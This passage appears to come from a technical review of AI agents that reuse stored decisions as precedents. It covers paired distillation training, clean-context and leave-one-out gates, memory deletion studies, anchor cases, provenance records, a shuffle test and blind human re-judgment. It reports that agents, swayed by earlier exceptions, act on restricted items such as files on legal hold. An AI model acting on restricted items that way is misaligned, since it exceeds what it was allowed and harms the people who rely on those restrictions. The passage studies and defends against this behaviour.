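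1. Generate 384 queues that each contain a restricted item and a cleared one, such as a file on legal hold and a file that the legal department has released. Vary which comes first. Make a second version of each queue in which the restricted record is cleared too.
2. Have the teacher work through every queue once. Tian and colleagues chose Qwen3.8-27B, which earlier exceptions barely affected. They would have stopped if it had wrongly acted on more than 19 of the 384 restricted items.
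3. Keep four of the teacher's replies from each usable conversation. Three are its decisions on the cleared item, the restricted item and an ordinary item, and in the other it moves on to the next item. This produced 2,808 examples.
4. Train the student to give the same replies. Training changes only a small set of added weights, which developers can remove later.
5. Accept the student only if it still completes ordinary items and does not ask the user about them much more often than before.

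A student that learned to refuse anything with a legal-hold tag would get the cleared file wrong, and one that repeated its last decision would often get the restricted file wrong. To match the teacher on both files, a student has to base its decision on each item's status.

Tian and colleagues trained 11 models this way. On new queues of the same three kinds, all reached a safe rate of about 99.9% or higher after a cleared item. One of them, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, had started at 47.1%. The models also acted on the cleared item at least as often as before, so they had not become safe by refusing.

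The pairing and the teacher both affected the results. When the training queues contained no cleared items, granite-4.2-8B had a safe rate of 42.1%, compared with 81.8% without training. With Nemotron-3.5-Lightning as the teacher, all three students in the comparison had safe rates below 40%. A developer who trains a new model on an affected model's decisions will therefore pass the fault on to the new model.

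The researchers also checked whether training had damaged the models' other abilities. All 11 models stayed within the set margins on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests. Results were more mixed on a third test, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions and had a margin of 5 points. GLM-4.7-Flash lost about 4 points, but the interval around that estimate reached 7.6. Qwen3.5-4B met the margin in one run and narrowly missed it in another.

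Training also carried over unevenly to new kinds of task. Tian and colleagues tested approving timesheets and dispatching repair work, neither of which appeared in training. Most student models still did well, but in Nemotron-Cascade-2 training removed only about 9% of the effect, compared with all of it on familiar tasks. The new tasks also came from the same generator as the training tasks. The researchers did not test a requester who deliberately arranges a queue to exploit earlier exceptions, or discretionary decisions, where no record states the right answer and the teacher's own judgment would become the standard.

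### A second judgment without the history

Tian and colleagues compared training against a "clean-context gate". When the agent wants to act on an item, the same model judges that item again in a new conversation, and the action goes ahead only if the model considers it permitted. The gate removed at least 64% of the effect in six of seven models, but none of it in granite-4.2-8B. It also requires an extra model call for each action and led agents to ask users about ordinary items more often.

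Training adds no calls or text once it is finished, and it removed more of the effect than the gate did in nearly every model where both were tried. The gate is easier to install because it needs neither a teacher nor access to the model's weights. A completely clean context would not suit a repository, though, because it removes the precedents that are supposed to guide the decision.

A "leave-one-out gate" comes closer to what a repository needs. It deletes a few earlier items from the history, runs the decision again, and blocks the action if the answer changes. In four models it removed between 59% and 95% of the effect, although in two of them the agent also completed fewer ordinary items or asked about them more often. A refund desk could decide a request again without one of the retrieved cases. If the answer changes, the decision depends on that single case and is worth showing to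 a person, though it isn't necessarily wrong, because precedents are meant to affect doubtful requests.

### Choosing which memories to keep

Another approach is to keep bad decisions out of the file or remove them later. Xiong and colleagues found that their agents did best when they stored only outputs that matched known answers. They also tested rules for deleting records. One rule removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. Another removed those it had retrieved at least five times with poor results on average.

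The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right. The same check determined both what the agent stored and which results counted as poor. This check was either a comparison with the known answers or an automatic evaluation by a language model.

| Judge | Records deleted | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
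| Known answers | Rarely retrieved | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Known answers | Poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Known answers | Both rules | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |
| Automatic check | None | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Automatic check | Rarely retrieved | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Automatic check | Poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Automatic check | Both rules | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |

Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents when a reliable judge assessed the results. With the automatic check instead, this rule lowered the network agent's score by more than seven points, because the check sometimes rated useful records as poor. Deleting rarely used records had little effect on accuracy and made the memory much smaller, for example cutting the hospital agent's from 1,012 records to 302. Deleting rarely used cases from a precedent repository calls for more care, since such a case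 may be the only decision on an unusual question.

Later studies also found that the benefit of deletion depends on how accurately the entries to delete are chosen. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested assistants that remember facts about users, such as "I live in Boston" followed a month later by "I moved to Austin". When labels correctly identified the outdated facts, deleting those facts raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points in three models. With the least reliable labels tested, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

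Wrongly deleting a current fact did more harm than wrongly keeping an old one. Filtering helped Claude Haiku 4.5 by 18.0 points when a fifth of the relevant labels were wrong in favour of keeping facts, and by 4.7 points when they were wrong in favour of deleting them. Keeping every fact but marking some as outdated also carried a risk, because wrong marks misled the model.

Vinayaka therefore tried deletion on one half of the questions first and used it on the other half only if it had done better than keeping everything. This gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. The gain over always deleting is small, and the questions were synthetic, but the procedure would suit a repository. Before retiring a group of precedents, a maintainer could replay requests with known answers with and without that group.

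In *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026), an agent periodically turned groups of failures into short rules and deleted the original records. Performance rose by 7.6 to 11.9 points in three settings, one of them a simulation. But in one long conversation the agent pruned 43% of its memory and finished 19.5 points below the baseline. Chauhan and colleagues blame the drop on their assumption that a memory involved in a failure must have caused it, when the task may just have been hard. A repository that removed every precedent linked to a complaint would make the same mistake. In *Speculate with Memory*, pruning barely changed accuracy on a household benchmark, which went from 40.0% to 40.4%. The memory there held only hundreds of records, so clutter may not yet have been a problem.

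Deleting a bad rule may also leave its effects behind. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that an agent records what it does when it follows a stored rule. If someone deletes the rule, the agent can work it out again from those records. AutoRefine, an existing method that scores and prunes stored rules, beat plain storage in only two of nine settings, though it also differed from plain storage in other ways.

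Wang and colleagues instead kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for each task and discarded it afterwards. In all four settings where they compared the two approaches, this scored between 3.3 and 28.0 points higher than storing the guidance. The result supports keeping the facts of decided cases and being wary of summaries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the old records can still pass on errors.

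### Anchor cases and provenance records

These results and the models of accumulation suggest several further checks that the experiments did not test as safeguards for a precedent repository. One is to keep a set of anchor cases, decided by people, that no number of machine decisions may outweigh. This is an inference from the nearest-case example, in which order stopped mattering once only the original cases counted.

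Suppose people decided that example's two original cases, an approval at 0 and a refusal at 1. The system has already allowed a request at 0.4, and one now arrives at 0.6. The nearest stored case is the approval at 0.4, but the nearest human decision is the refusal at 1. Because the two conflict, the system would send the request to a person, whose answer would become a new anchor. People would then spend their time on cases where the system's earlier decisions are starting to lead it away from human ones.

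Maintainers should enforce the priority of anchors in software, because an instruction that anchors come first may not be enough. Yao and colleagues told their models to apply the written criteria, but the labels of past cases still moved decisions by tens of points. Anchors also need review, because a fixed human decision can become outdated like any other.

A provenance record shows where a decision came from. Wang and colleagues attach to each task record the identifiers of the stored rules visible to the agent at the time, and keep those identifiers even after deleting the rules. They use them for analysis, and it is an inference that they could also be used to repair a repository. Each entry should list every precedent shown to the model, because the model's explanation may omit the ones that influenced it. The entry should also record who or what made the decision and which version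 of the policy applied.

When a maintainer finds a wrong label, she can look up the decisions made with that case in view. If ten decisions used it, and ten more used each of those, she might have to review 110 decisions. But if a decision keeps its label when someone decides it again without the bad precedent, the error has not passed through it to later cases, so she doesn't need to trace the error further through that decision.

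### The shuffle test

A shuffle test measures how much a repository's decisions depend on the order of arrival. It extends Xu and colleagues' comparison of an agent memory built from the same records forwards and backwards. A maintainer could run it like this:

1. Freeze the starting file, the policy, the model version, the search settings and the rule for storing decisions. Choose 200 past requests that fall under the same policy, and set aside 100 others as probes.
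2. Draw 20 random orders of the 200 requests.
3. Run each order twice, starting from a fresh copy of the file each time. Decide every request in a new conversation and store the decision before moving on.
4. After each run, decide the 100 probes without storing the answers.
5. For each request and probe, calculate how often two runs in the same order disagree and how often two runs in different orders disagree. Subtract the same-order rate from the different-order rate, then average the results separately for requests and probes.
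6. Repeat the runs without storing any decisions. The difference for the requests should now be close to zero. If it isn't, something other than the repository is carrying over between requests.

The subtraction is necessary because a model may answer the same question differently by chance. Suppose half of the orders give a request an 80% chance of approval and the other half give it a 40% chance. Two runs in different orders will disagree 48% of the time, but two runs in the same order will disagree 40% of the time, so the order effect is the remaining 8 percentage points. In general, the expected difference is twice the variance of the approval chance across orders, so it is zero only if order does not affect that chance.

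Retaining decisions can also magnify chance, because an accidental early approval may influence later decisions. To measure this effect, the maintainer can repeat runs in the same order, with and without storage, and compare how often their decisions disagree. To compute a confidence interval, the maintainer should resample whole orders, because decisions within a run depend on each other.

The test takes about 20,000 decisions, roughly twice as many as Yao and colleagues' verification experiment. The probes matter most to future users because they show whether the files would lead to different decisions on new requests. The maintainer could test for selection effects instead by keeping the order fixed and leaving out a different random tenth of the requests in each run. Neither version of the test shows which resulting file is right.

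### Blind re-judgment

The authorised deciders have to judge old cases again, without seeing the stored labels, to find out which file is right, because drift is defined as movement away from their fresh judgment. The closest thing to a trial of this is Yao and colleagues' check of their own materials, in which people who could not see the stored labels agreed with them on all 20 cases they judged.

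That result shows the procedure is workable, but 20 cases is a small sample. Even if 14% of the labels in a file were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. If a sample of 100 produced no disagreements, the error rate would probably be below about 3%. The cases were also new, so they had had no time to drift.

A maintainer should draw part of the sample at random to estimate the error rate of the whole file, and part from the most frequently retrieved cases, where errors do the most harm. The deciders should work separately and see the cases in different orders, mixed with ordinary requests. Otherwise the review could introduce order effects of its own.

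### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Acts on | Effect addressed | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label re-verification | Labels at retrieval | Spread of wrong labels | Removed most of the movement in one experiment but missed its planned goal | Extra model calls and the verifier's own errors |
| Paired Decision Distillation | The model's weights | Misuse of correct exceptions | Near-complete success in 11 models on familiar tasks, uneven on new ones | Training and a suitable teacher |
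| Clean-context gate | Each action | Misuse of correct exceptions | Worked in six of seven models | A model call per action and more questions to users |
| Selective storage | New decisions | Spread of wrong decisions | Helped three agents when the judge was reliable | A reliable check of every decision |
| Deletion | Stored cases | Outdated or misleading cases | Large gains or losses, depending on the judge | Loss of useful cases |
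| Anchor cases | The influence of machine decisions | Order effects and drift | Inference from models of accumulation | Human decisions and regular review |
| Provenance records | Links between decisions | Errors that outlast a deleted case | Used for analysis, not tested as a repair | Record-keeping and follow-up reviews |
| Shuffle test | The whole system | Measures order effects | Inference from experiments that reversed a memory | About 20,000 model decisions |
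| Blind re-judgment | A sample of labels | Measures drift | Used once, on 20 new cases | The authorised deciders' time |

Some of these safeguards can undermine each other. A verifier that replaces every label will overwrite the anchor cases unless the maintainer exempts them. Deleting a precedent also destroys facts that reviewers may need when they examine later decisions based on it, so it is safer to hide the case from the search and keep it in an archive.
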